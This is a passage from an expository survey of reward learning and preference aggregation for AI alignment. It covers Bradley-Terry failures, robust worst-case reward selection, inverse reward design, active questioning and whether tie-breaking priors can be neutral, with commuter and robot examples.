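| Q | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| R | 100 | −30 | 0.47 |
| S | 300 | −40 | 0.87 |

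All three commuters prefer Q to P, but the model ranks P higher. The best-fitting weights are about 0.0015 for quiet and −0.011 for time saved, even though nobody dislikes saving time. The commuters disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs involve much larger differences. The model has only two weights, and if they were changed enough to put Q above P, it would fit the other pairs worse.

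Real raters are rarely unanimous, so the practical importance of this failure is uncertain. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. They prove that the failure can persist with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks. When the reward is a weighted sum, they can restore Pareto optimality by changing the data if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and are all the same size, but majority consistency can still fail.

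Ge and colleagues changed the rule instead. Their method favours responses that win the most majority contests, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. It meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that developers can run on real, incomplete preference data. This algorithm doesn't always meet the standards, but it violates them less often than Bradley-Terry fitting does.

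### Newer ways to combine feedback

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes that developers openly choose a voting rule and train with a loss function designed to match it. Developers could also keep people's rewards separate for longer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes building each person's reward from a few shared components. A voting rule can then combine the rankings these rewards produce, which avoids putting the rewards on a common scale but ignores how strongly people feel.

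In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses equally consistently, as measured by β. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time. Even then, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility.

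Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that raters would not, on average, reject in favour of any other mix. The standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and can be much worse than that when the tuned model must stay close to its starting point.

The guarantee only limits how much utility is lost in the worst case, so Nash learning can still pick the wrong option. It would choose Y for the three flatmates, because Y wins 54% of the pooled choices. But if the flatmates' choices are equally noisy, as Gölz and colleagues assume, X has the higher total utility. With β = 5 and each person's less preferred option worth 0, Y gives them 60% of the average utility that X would.

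With many choices from each person, Gölz and colleagues could recover everyone's utilities apart from an added constant. Adding those utilities gives the logit sum again. This sum gives the right answer only if everyone's choices are equally noisy.

If half of a population picks X and half picks Y, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly. Asking each person the same question twice would help tell these cases apart, because indifferent people who answer at random would contradict themselves half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. They also cite work that uses response times as evidence of how strongly people feel. But a slow answer may come from someone who finds the options equally good or someone who reads slowly, so a developer who uses response times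 has to decide how to compare one person's speed with another's.

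## Whether to select one reward at all

The commuter's assistant has to choose a route, but it doesn't have to choose a reward function first. It could keep every reward function that fits the evidence and look for a route that does tolerably well under all of them, or it could ask the commuter a question. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much they could lose if it isn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that a solver given only the feasibility constraints may even return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

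In their later paper on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli call this the "best-case" approach, because it is sure to work only if the arbitrary choice is right. Their method in that paper averages over the feasible set, with equal weight on policies. Other researchers keep the whole set. For example, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns a set of feasible reward functions when the behaviour of two competing players doesn't identify a single one.

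### Minimising the largest possible loss

In Lazzati and Metelli's robust framework, every piece of evidence becomes a constraint on the true reward function. If an expert acted optimally, the reward function must make the expert's policy optimal. If someone prefers one journey to another, it must give the preferred journey at least as high a total reward as the other. A designer can therefore combine demonstrations with comparisons or any other evidence they can write as a constraint.

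Each use of the reward function then gets a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad decision x would be if r were the true reward function. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, x is a number and the loss is its distance from the true gap in expected reward. The robust decision is the x that minimises

the largest L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

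Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use. It is the lowest limit on the loss that a designer can guarantee. If it is too high, the designer needs more evidence, stronger assumptions or a weaker guarantee.

This refines the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for a harmless choice, which only answers yes or no. Suppose the evidence leaves two reward functions. One gives 1 to action a and 0 to action b, and the other gives 0.9 to a and 1 to b. They disagree about the best action, so the choice between them isn't harmless. But an agent that always takes a loses at most 0.1, and one that takes a ten times out of eleven has an expected loss of at most 0.09. (The paper suggests taking each action half the time, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward function.)

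### A range of answers on a simulated road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the framework with a three-lane road, on which a driver passes balls, squares and triangles. Alice values a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The task is to estimate how much she prefers the policy of always steering right to that of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The program is given only the range of her values, 0 to 1, and six pieces of evidence that they must fit: one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between single journeys.

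The program searches the feasible set for the smallest and largest possible gaps, which are −0.62 and 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most half the range, or 0.82. A program that used an arbitrary feasible reward function could return 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64.

The midpoint was wrong by only 0.19, partly by luck. The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't settle which way of driving Alice prefers. Someone acting on the estimate would learn more from the 0.82 than from the 0.2, just as a government learns more from economists' bounds on a subsidy's effect than from a single number that depends on a normalisation.

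For an estimate like this, the robust answer halves the worst possible error, which is the largest reduction possible, but it can help much more in planning. If the person is a perfect optimiser, an agent that repeats their policy in the same environment loses nothing under any feasible reward function, whereas an agent that plans with the zero reward could do anything.

### A robust reward that contradicts the evidence

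Sometimes a designer needs to output a reward function, perhaps because the planning software requires one. The robust choice may then lie outside the feasible set. Suppose an assistant must book a holiday, and the evidence leaves two reward functions:

| | Beach | Mountains | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the assistant plans with one of the two feasible reward functions and the other is true, it loses 1. If it plans with a reward function that ranks the lake first, it loses 0.5 whichever of the two is true. But neither feasible reward function ranks the lake first, and no blend of them does either, because every blend gives the lake 0.5 and gives the beach or the mountains at least as much.

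This example is essentially from Lazzati and Metelli, who know of no earlier work that looked for a reward function outside the feasible set. Their robust reward function is meant to get a safe decision from a planner. Anyone who read it as a description of the traveller would conclude that the traveller loves lakes, which the evidence rules out.

### How large the rewards may be

Worst-case planning fails if nothing limits the size of the rewards. For the commuter who always takes route A, the weights (k, k) and (k, −k) both fit this behavior for any positive k. In the other town, taking E loses 3k under the first pair, and taking F loses 3k under the second. The worst-case regret of E, F and any mixture of them therefore grows with k. Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the method can't choose between them.

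A designer therefore has to limit the weights, and the limit affects the choice. The table shows the mixture of E and F with the smallest worst-case regret under four limits:

| Limit on the weights | Largest regret from E | Largest regret from F | Chance of taking F | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute weight at most 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | 2.68 | 3 | 47% | 1.42 |
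| Sum of absolute weights at most 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |
| w_q from −1 to 1, w_t from −0.2 to 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 83% | 0.5 |

Under the first limit, the assistant tosses a coin, as it would have without seeing the commuter. Only the last limit, which assumes that nobody strongly dislikes saving time, leads it to clearly prefer the fast route. Lazzati and Metelli object more generally that nobody knows what bias a designer introduces by choosing one bounded set over another.

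A defender of worst-case methods can reply that a limit is easier to justify than a complete reward function. A designer can ask commuters how much extra quiet would make up for a longer ride, or try several limits and see whether the route changes. This is a good reply when the answer is stable, but in the commuter's case it isn't, and the last row depends on the same background knowledge about commuters that a Bayesian would put into a prior.

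The 1.2 in the third row also depends on the assumption that the commuter never makes a mistake. If taking A might be worse for them than B by up to 1, the figure rises to 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli warn that a stricter assumption about behaviour lowers the loss a designer can calculate but raises the loss if the assumption is false, which the designer can't calculate.

### Degrees of fit

The feasible set excludes a reward function even if it only just fails to explain the person's behaviour. The weights (1, 2.1) make B better than A by 0.1, and the weights (0, 1) make it better by 1, so both are excluded if the person always takes A and is assumed to optimise perfectly. *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, instead measures how far the person's policy falls short of the best policy under each reward function, here 0.1 and 1, and lets the designer choose how large a shortfall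 to accept.

The main motive is practical. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently in environments with very many states, even when both the rewards and the dynamics are weighted sums of known features. Their algorithm can still check whether a given reward function falls within the tolerance there, using an amount of data that depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

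The grading still requires assumptions about scale. The weights (0, 0.01) describe the same tastes as (0, 1), but their shortfall is only 0.01, and the zero reward still fits perfectly. A designer who accepts every reward with a shortfall below 0.05 therefore accepts a scaled-down version of almost every preference.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar

Worst-case planning succeeds most clearly when an agent meets something its evidence doesn't cover. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) choose the policy with the highest total reward under the least favourable reward weights, each between −1 and 1, that fit the evidence. They showed their agent an expert crossing a small grid with four kinds of terrain, then placed the agent in a larger grid with a fifth kind. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the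 expert. An agent with a randomly chosen weight for the new terrain sometimes crossed it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same caution to reward functions that engineers write by hand. An engineer usually has particular environments in mind, so the paper treats the written reward function as evidence about the true one:

probability of writing a reward function ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

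Here β measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. Suppose the engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and tests it only on maps of dirt and grass. If the robot later meets lava and follows the written reward literally, it may go straight across. But any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the written weight is no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were in the prior. The robot samples weights from its posterior and plans for the worst case among them.

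The researchers tested this on maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of features that matched behaviour planned from the labels and also estimate how uncertain to be about that sum. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised, since the training maps had given no reason to trust one sensor over the other.

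As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. More evidence can correct this. In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart between two unexplained blocks, one blue and one yellow. After learning from an expert who had met only the blue block and moved away from it, the agent avoided both. When the researchers added an expert who had passed the yellow block without harm, the agent began to pass it too.

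### Low reward or high regret

A designer who guards against the worst case must also decide what counts as bad. Huang and colleagues guard against a low total reward. If the commuter's weights lie between −1 and 1, route E is worth at least −0.5 but F could be worth as little as −3.5, so under their rule the assistant always takes E. If it guarded against regret instead, it would choose between E and F by tossing a coin.

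The preference for E depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If the designer describes both routes relative to F, F scores (0, 0) and E scores (0, −3). F is then always worth 0 and E could be worth −3, so the assistant takes F, even though neither the routes nor the commuter has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that rewards need a reference point. They tried three: staying at the start, the average features of the training behaviour, and the other paths available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. With the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

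They also had to decide whether the least favourable weights may change from one step to the next. Allowing this worked better in their tests, probably because a small sample is unlikely to contain a single set of weights that is bad for every kind of terrain. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting the weights change may be too pessimistic, since there may be no single person who holds all of them at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same options, and none of these papers shows that one option is right in general.

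Regret removes the arbitrary zero because it compares policies under the same reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer it for a related reason. An agent that guards against a low total may give up a good policy because of a reward function under which every policy does badly. Under regret, a policy counts as bad only where another would have done better. Regret is harder to compute, since the program must find the best competing policy for each possible reward function.

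### Between the average and the worst case

An agent that thinks only about the worst case may become useless, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this example to argue for a compromise. Their method starts with a posterior over reward functions and maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases)

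The designer chooses λ, from 0 to 1, and what share of cases counts as the worst, such as 5%. Setting λ to 1 gives the policy that is best on average, and setting it to 0 gives the policy that is best when only the worst cases count.

Suppose the assistant gives 95% probability to the weights (1, 1) and 5% to (1, −1). Route E is worth 1 either way, while F is worth 4 or −2. If the worst 5% of cases count, the assistant takes F only when λ is above about 0.53. If the worst 10% count, F is worth 4 in half of those cases, so it is at least as good as E for every λ. Brown and colleagues want designers to adjust the caution to the application, so that a car that sees a strange object on the road is more cautious than a vacuum cleaner that sees a strange pattern on the carpet. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement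 and unknown dynamics.

Their tests show how much an agent's behavior depends on the measure of performance. In a small grid, a demonstrator kept to white cells, but the demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where the quickest way out crossed red cells. Two agents with the same posterior over rewards left that corner differently. The one that guarded against a low total reward took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. The one that guarded against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red cells altogether.

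### When doing nothing is the risky choice

Caution can mean acting more often, as Brown and colleagues' other example shows. A factory can replace the parts of an ageing machine at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing at a cost that is usually low but occasionally enormous. The agent that maximised average performance never replaced anything. The agent that considered only the worst 1% of cases sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing, and always did so in the last.

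A robot that stays put when it is uncertain is therefore safe only where staying put is harmless, which is usually true in a grid with lava but often false on a motorway or in a hospital. Inaction doesn't need special treatment if the designer treats its harm as uncertain, like the harm of any other action. The method will then weigh that harm, as it did in the factory, but the designer has to have thought of it. If the listed features don't include the traffic behind the car, being cautious about their weights won't stop the car from braking.

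### Asking the person

If both weights are between −1 and 1, the assistant can't guarantee an expected regret below 1.5. Asking whether the commuter likes to arrive sooner would reduce this to zero. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the question that leaves the smallest worst-case loss even after its least helpful answer.

Regan and Boutilier built a system around this idea. It asks questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" and uses the current regret to decide which reward to ask about next. They found that rough knowledge of most rewards is often enough for a good policy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the engineer designing the reward to choose from a set of candidate reward functions, and treats the choice as evidence about the true one.

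Questions take up people's time, and whether one is worth asking depends not only on the feasible set but also on how probable each reward in it is and how often the answer will be used. Suppose answering reduces the commuter's reward by 0.5. If the assistant is 95% sure that the weights are (1, 1) and otherwise expects (1, −1), taking F without asking loses 0.15 on average, so it shouldn't ask before a single trip. Over 20 trips the expected loss is 3, so it should ask. A worst-case planner ignores these probabilities and would ask even before a single trip, because it could lose 1.5.

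The answers also need interpreting. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions because, as they point out, people find it very hard to put numbers on their preferences. An assistant can rephrase these questions as choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, but it then has to assume that the person handles probabilities consistently. Regan and Boutilier's system also doesn't address the risk that people may confuse the immediate reward of a situation with its long-term value. For example, a commuter may say that they like being on the platform because the train leaves from there, and an assistant that recorded this as an immediate reward might keep them on the platform.

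Careful wording and follow-up questions can reduce such errors, and an assistant can treat each answer as noisy evidence, as it would the person's other choices. It then needs a model of how people answer questions, which is easier to test than a model of everything they do. But some decisions can't wait for an answer. A car that meets a strange object at speed must act before anyone can reply, so it still needs a rule for what to do.

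## Whether a tie-breaking rule can be neutral

A neutral tie-breaking rule would add nothing of its own to the evidence. The main argument against the possibility of such a rule is that any rule's result depends on how the designer describes the options, and the person's behaviour doesn't show which description is right.

### The same routes in minutes

The commuter's scores for time saved have had no units so far. Suppose one unit is ten minutes, so route A saves 10 minutes and route B saves 20. The commuter always takes A. Under the Euclidean limit, maximum margin gives weights in the direction of the difference between the routes, (2, −1), so saving ten minutes is worth −0.5 units of quiet. If the designer records the same times in minutes, the difference becomes (2, −10). Each minute saved is then worth −5 units of quiet, so saving ten minutes is worth −50.

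Suppose that in a third town the assistant must choose between G = (2, 1) and H = (1, 0), in the original units. G is quieter and ten minutes faster than H.

| Unit of time | A minus B | Ten minutes saved, in units of quiet | Assistant takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | (2, −0.17) | −0.014 | G |
| Ten minutes | (2, −1) | −0.5 | G |
| One minute | (2, −10) | −50 | H |

If the designer measures time in minutes, the commuter gets the slower, noisier route. The Euclidean limit adds the squares of the two weights, which requires some way to compare a weight on quiet with a weight on time, and the commuter's choices don't determine that comparison.

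A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which cancels the units. The answer then depends on which routes the designer uses to calculate the standard deviations. With A and B alone, saving ten minutes is worth −2 units of quiet, and the assistant takes H. With A, B, E and F, saving ten minutes is worth −0.3 units, and the assistant takes G.

A cleverer rule could give the same answer under every description, but that answer would be useless. We can describe the commuter by two numbers, the advantage of A over B, which is 2w_q − w_t, and the weight on time saved, w_t. The commuter's choices show that the first number isn't negative but don't constrain the second. The same is true if the second number is instead the weight on time lost (−w_t) or twice the weight on quiet (2w_q). The evidence has the same form in all three descriptions, so a rule that uses only the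 evidence must return the same second number, s, in each. Then w_t = s and −w_t = s, so w_t and s are both zero. Since 2w_q = s as well, w_q is also zero, and the rule has selected the zero reward. To avoid this, a rule must either return many reward functions or treat some descriptions as better than others.

### Even odds and short descriptions

Priors have the same problem. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. It is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

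Suppose a designer knows that the commuter likes both quiet and saving time, and that a unit of one is never worth more than two units of the other. If the designer puts a uniform prior from 0.5 to 2 on the value of a unit of time, measured in units of quiet, then a unit of time is worth more than a unit of quiet with probability 2/3. If the designer instead puts the same prior on the value of a unit of quiet, measured in units of time, that probability falls to 1/3. All these trade-offs fit a commuter who always takes A, so observing more of the commuter's mornings can't correct either prior. The bias that Lazzati and Metelli found in the uniform cube of rewards arises in a similar way, with policies in place of trade-offs.

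Jaynes's proposed solution is to find the changes of description that leave the problem the same, and then choose a prior that those changes also leave the same. Here, swapping quiet and time turns each trade-off into its inverse. A prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the trade-off is unchanged by this swap and gives a probability of 1/2. But the designer must first judge that quiet and time are interchangeable, and anyone who thinks that most commuters care more about time will disagree. If changes of unit should make no difference either, the prior must be uniform over an infinite range of logarithms, so its probabilities can't add up to one.

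A prior based on simplicity depends on the language used to describe reward functions. Suppose each extra symbol halves a reward function's probability. If the language has a word for time saved, the reward function with weights (1, −1) needs a minus sign, so it is half as probable as the one with weights (1, 1). If the language has a word for time lost instead, the function that was written as (1, 1) needs the minus sign and becomes the less probable of the two.

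The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity limits this effect. For any two programming languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant c, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. An explanation that is shorter than its rival by more than 2c in one language is therefore shorter in both. For example, a rule that predicts a million choices will be shorter than a list of those choices in any ordinary language. But (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ by one symbol, and a translator may take thousands, so the theorem may not settle which of them is simpler.

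Armstrong and Mindermann note that c can be arbitrarily large, because someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes a favoured explanation. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

### What the two sides disagree about

A statistician might find this unremarkable, since every estimate from limited data depends on some choice of variables or penalties. Medicine and astronomy manage anyway, because most of these choices stop mattering as data come in. Suppose the commuter visits the other town once and takes the fast route F over the slow route E. Maximum margin now gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so saving ten minutes is worth 0.5 units of quiet. After this one observation, the answer is the same whether the designer works in hours or minutes, because the method now makes the two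 margins equal, and changing the unit of time doesn't affect that equation.

Any value from 0 to 2 fits both choices, and the rule still selects one of them. But every one of these values favours G over H, so if the assistant only has to choose between G and H, the rule assumes nothing about the commuter's values beyond what their choices showed.

A sceptic can accept all of this, because the dispute is about questions that no observed choice could settle. A designer who wrongly assumes that the commuter dislikes saving time makes a prediction that the commuter's choice of F proves wrong. But two answers can fit every choice a person will ever make and still differ on whether that person is better off at the office, or whether a habit is a want or a mistake. In those cases, a wrong rule never produces a wrong prediction, so the comparison with medicine and astronomy fails.

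How often the tie-breaking rule matters depends on the designer's goal. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts imitation, which can at best match human performance, with learning what people care about so that an AI system can maximise it. An imitator mostly faces situations where people's choices can correct it, but a system that maximises an inferred reward will look for options nobody has tried, where the rule matters more.

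A designer can also defend a rule by giving reasons to think it is right about people, and some of these reasons support a particular description. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, studies how AI systems learn an individual's values when they represent the world in a similar way to people. If commuters think about noise in terms of whether they can read, a designer has a factual reason to use a feature for journeys quiet enough to read on instead of decibels. Such reasons won't settle every case, because one commuter may think in minutes and another only about whether they arrive late.

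### Short assumptions about complex values

Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions are meant for choosing between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. These assumptions can be simple even though human values are complicated, because an assumption can be much shorter than what it picks out. For example, the instruction "use the wishes in her diary" has six words, however long the diary is.

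For a software agent, the assumption could be a short search procedure. It looks in the agent's program for one part that scores possible histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it can confirm that all the agent's actions come from running the second part on the first, it returns the first part as the reward function. Otherwise it returns the zero reward. The procedure might be a few dozen lines long even if the scoring part is millions of lines long.

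This procedure would return the zero reward for a human brain, because brains aren't organised into such clear parts. Nobody has written a version for people, though it could include a lot of knowledge about how human minds work and still be shorter than a description of human values.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what looking inside an agent can reveal. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and expect to win because the cards favor her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though her reward function in the second is the exact negative of the first.

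If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. For a human Alice, we would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for normative assumptions to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly convincing, because whether Alice wants the money seems to be a factual question, even if her call doesn't reveal the answer. The ethical question is which of her wants an assistant should serve and which of her choices it should treat as mistakes.

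The strongest objection is that a short assumption can easily be false. The assumption that everyone wants the opposite of what they choose is also short, and no behaviour could refute it.

### Rational people who are unsure what they value

Perfect rationality is one possible normative assumption, and it excludes many of the strange explanations, but some ambiguity would remain even if it were true. Suppose one commuter knows that their weights on quiet and saving time are both 1. Another also has a weight of 1 on quiet but is unsure about saving time. Because she might come to love reading on the train, she thinks her weight on saving time is equally likely to be 3 or −1, so its expected value is 1. If both commuters maximise expected reward, they will make the same choice between any two routes.

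Suppose the assistant learns that people like the second commuter almost always come to love the long ride. It should then choose the slow route E for her but still choose F for the first commuter.

An assistant can tell the two commuters apart by their behaviour if they have a chance to learn. The unsure commuter would give up something for a trial week on the slow train, and the other would not. The assistant could also tell the commuter what it knows and see what she does. If it knows no more than she does, it should treat the two commuters alike. The ambiguity therefore causes harm mainly when an assistant acts on information about someone's values without sharing it. This is harder with real people because they may not weigh their own uncertainty consistently.

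### How people read each other's goals

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Psychologists have tried to measure some of these assumptions.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. In one experiment, the animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. In another, they saw a longer path and rated what the goal had been at an earlier point. The researchers compared these ratings with programs that work like Bayesian IRL. Each program assumed that the dot plans well but noisily and that every step has a cost. The programs differed in their priors over goals. The table shows how closely each one's predictions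 correlated with people's average ratings:

| Assumption about the goal | Rating the current goal | Rating an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Simple rule: whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and that complicated goals can always fit it better than simple ones. The participants resolved this ambiguity similarly to the third program, which assumes that goals last but sometimes change.

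The simple rule did nearly as well, so the high correlations alone are weak evidence that people reason by working backwards from plans. Better evidence comes from trials in which the dot's last step fitted two goals equally well. If the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap that led more directly to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The simple rule couldn't predict this because it didn't use the earlier path.

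The instructions also guided participants' inferences. In the first experiment, they described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, and the animations labelled the three candidate goals. The experiment therefore shows how people choose from a short list of goals, but not how they decide which goals belong on it.

A later paper, *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, reports that similar models can also closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe evidence that by age five, children assume people plan their actions to get the most reward for the least cost, but say the origins of this ability remain uncertain. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* explains that some theories of how infants understand goals emphasise their own experience of moving, while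 others emphasise visible cues, such as an object starting to move by itself.

These are factual findings about observers. To use them as a tie-breaking rule, a designer must add the claim that people usually have the goals that observers attribute to them. That claim is also factual, and often reasonable, but there is evidence against it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that language models' implicit model of human decisions matches how rationally people expect others to act, not how people actually act. An assistant with this expectation would attribute a good reason to every lapse. Gormann and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that AI systems may mistake human irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

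Shared expectations may also differ from place to place. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Each of the two maze experiments used 16 people recruited through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would make the same inferences.

### Charity in interpretation

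Some philosophers argue that we can't interpret anyone without assuming that they are broadly reasonable. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's six principles bear directly on rewards. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and wanting what the interpreter thinks he should.

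Lewis's improved version still allows Karl to differ from the interpreter, but a common set of basic values, combined with each person's beliefs, must roughly produce that person's desires. The match need only be approximate because upbringing also affects what people value, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

For the commuter who always takes A, the Rationalization Principle allows both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but rules out the explanation that the commuter hates quiet and always picks the worst route. Charity then favours (1, 1), since most interpreters would rather save time. Lewis anticipates the complaint that this is only the interpreter's opinion and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

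Lewis regards these principles as part of what words like "desire" mean, not as forecasts or moral advice. He also makes the factual claim that almost everyone has beliefs and desires that fit them. His point about meaning is a strong answer to one part of the planner-reward theorem, because if a state reliably leads someone to avoid noise, calling it a desire for noise misuses the word.

The answer works less well when the principles conflict. Lewis admits that several compromises may then be equally good, and gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He refuses to believe that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and says that a proof that they could would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Even if he is right, a designer can't program a constraint that nobody has found. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*,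 Lewis (1983) called his original question "unduly individualistic" because it treated Karl in isolation from others of his kind. Evidence about other commuters would give the commuter's assistant some of the missing constraints.

Donald Davidson, whose work on interpretation Lewis draws on, thought charity was necessary for interpreting anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that an interpreter may revise any particular conclusion about a person but can't give up the principle of charity. He accepted that more than one interpretation will always fit, and compared the alternatives to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. That comparison suits reward functions that differ only in scale or by a constant, but not (1, 1) and (1, −1), which lead the assistant to take different routes in the other town.

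The strongest objection to charity is that it makes other people look too much like the interpreter. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, says that Davidson's method "enforces" the conclusion that a speaker's beliefs are largely like the interpreter's own. If the method were applied to desires, an interpreter could treat the reader who enjoys a long ride as a normal commuter who has misread the timetable. The interpreter would then be mistaking unusual values for errors, which is the opposite of the risk Gormann and Armstrong describe. A defender can reply that charity gives way to strong evidence, such as the reader choosing E over F, but a determined interpreter can explain that choice as another mistake.

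A weaker form of charity assumes only that each person's own values fit together. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a "generative rational structure", which lets an observer infer some of them from others. If the commuter hurries home every evening to put a child to bed, they probably want a faster train. This gives the assistant evidence that the commuter values saving time, which the choices between A and B didn't provide. But the assumption could also make the commuter's values seem more consistent than they are, since a devoted parent may still enjoy twenty minutes alone on the way home.

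### Asking people which choices were mistakes

An assistant could also ask the person. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* raises the question of why we are so sure that anchoring is a bias and not part of an odd reward function. In the social security experiment described earlier, a reward function that values chocolate more for people with certain digits would fit the data. One reason to reject it is that few people would defend their offer on those grounds once they knew about the effect.

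People's own accounts help the observer separate what they want from their mistakes. Suppose the commuter says they took B on those mornings because they were relying on an old timetable. It is a fact that the commuter disowns those choices, but it is an ethical claim that a considered judgement should overrule an earlier choice. The claim is attractive because it leaves the decision to the person it affects.

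But these judgements can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An assistant that decides when and how to ask for these judgements can therefore influence them.

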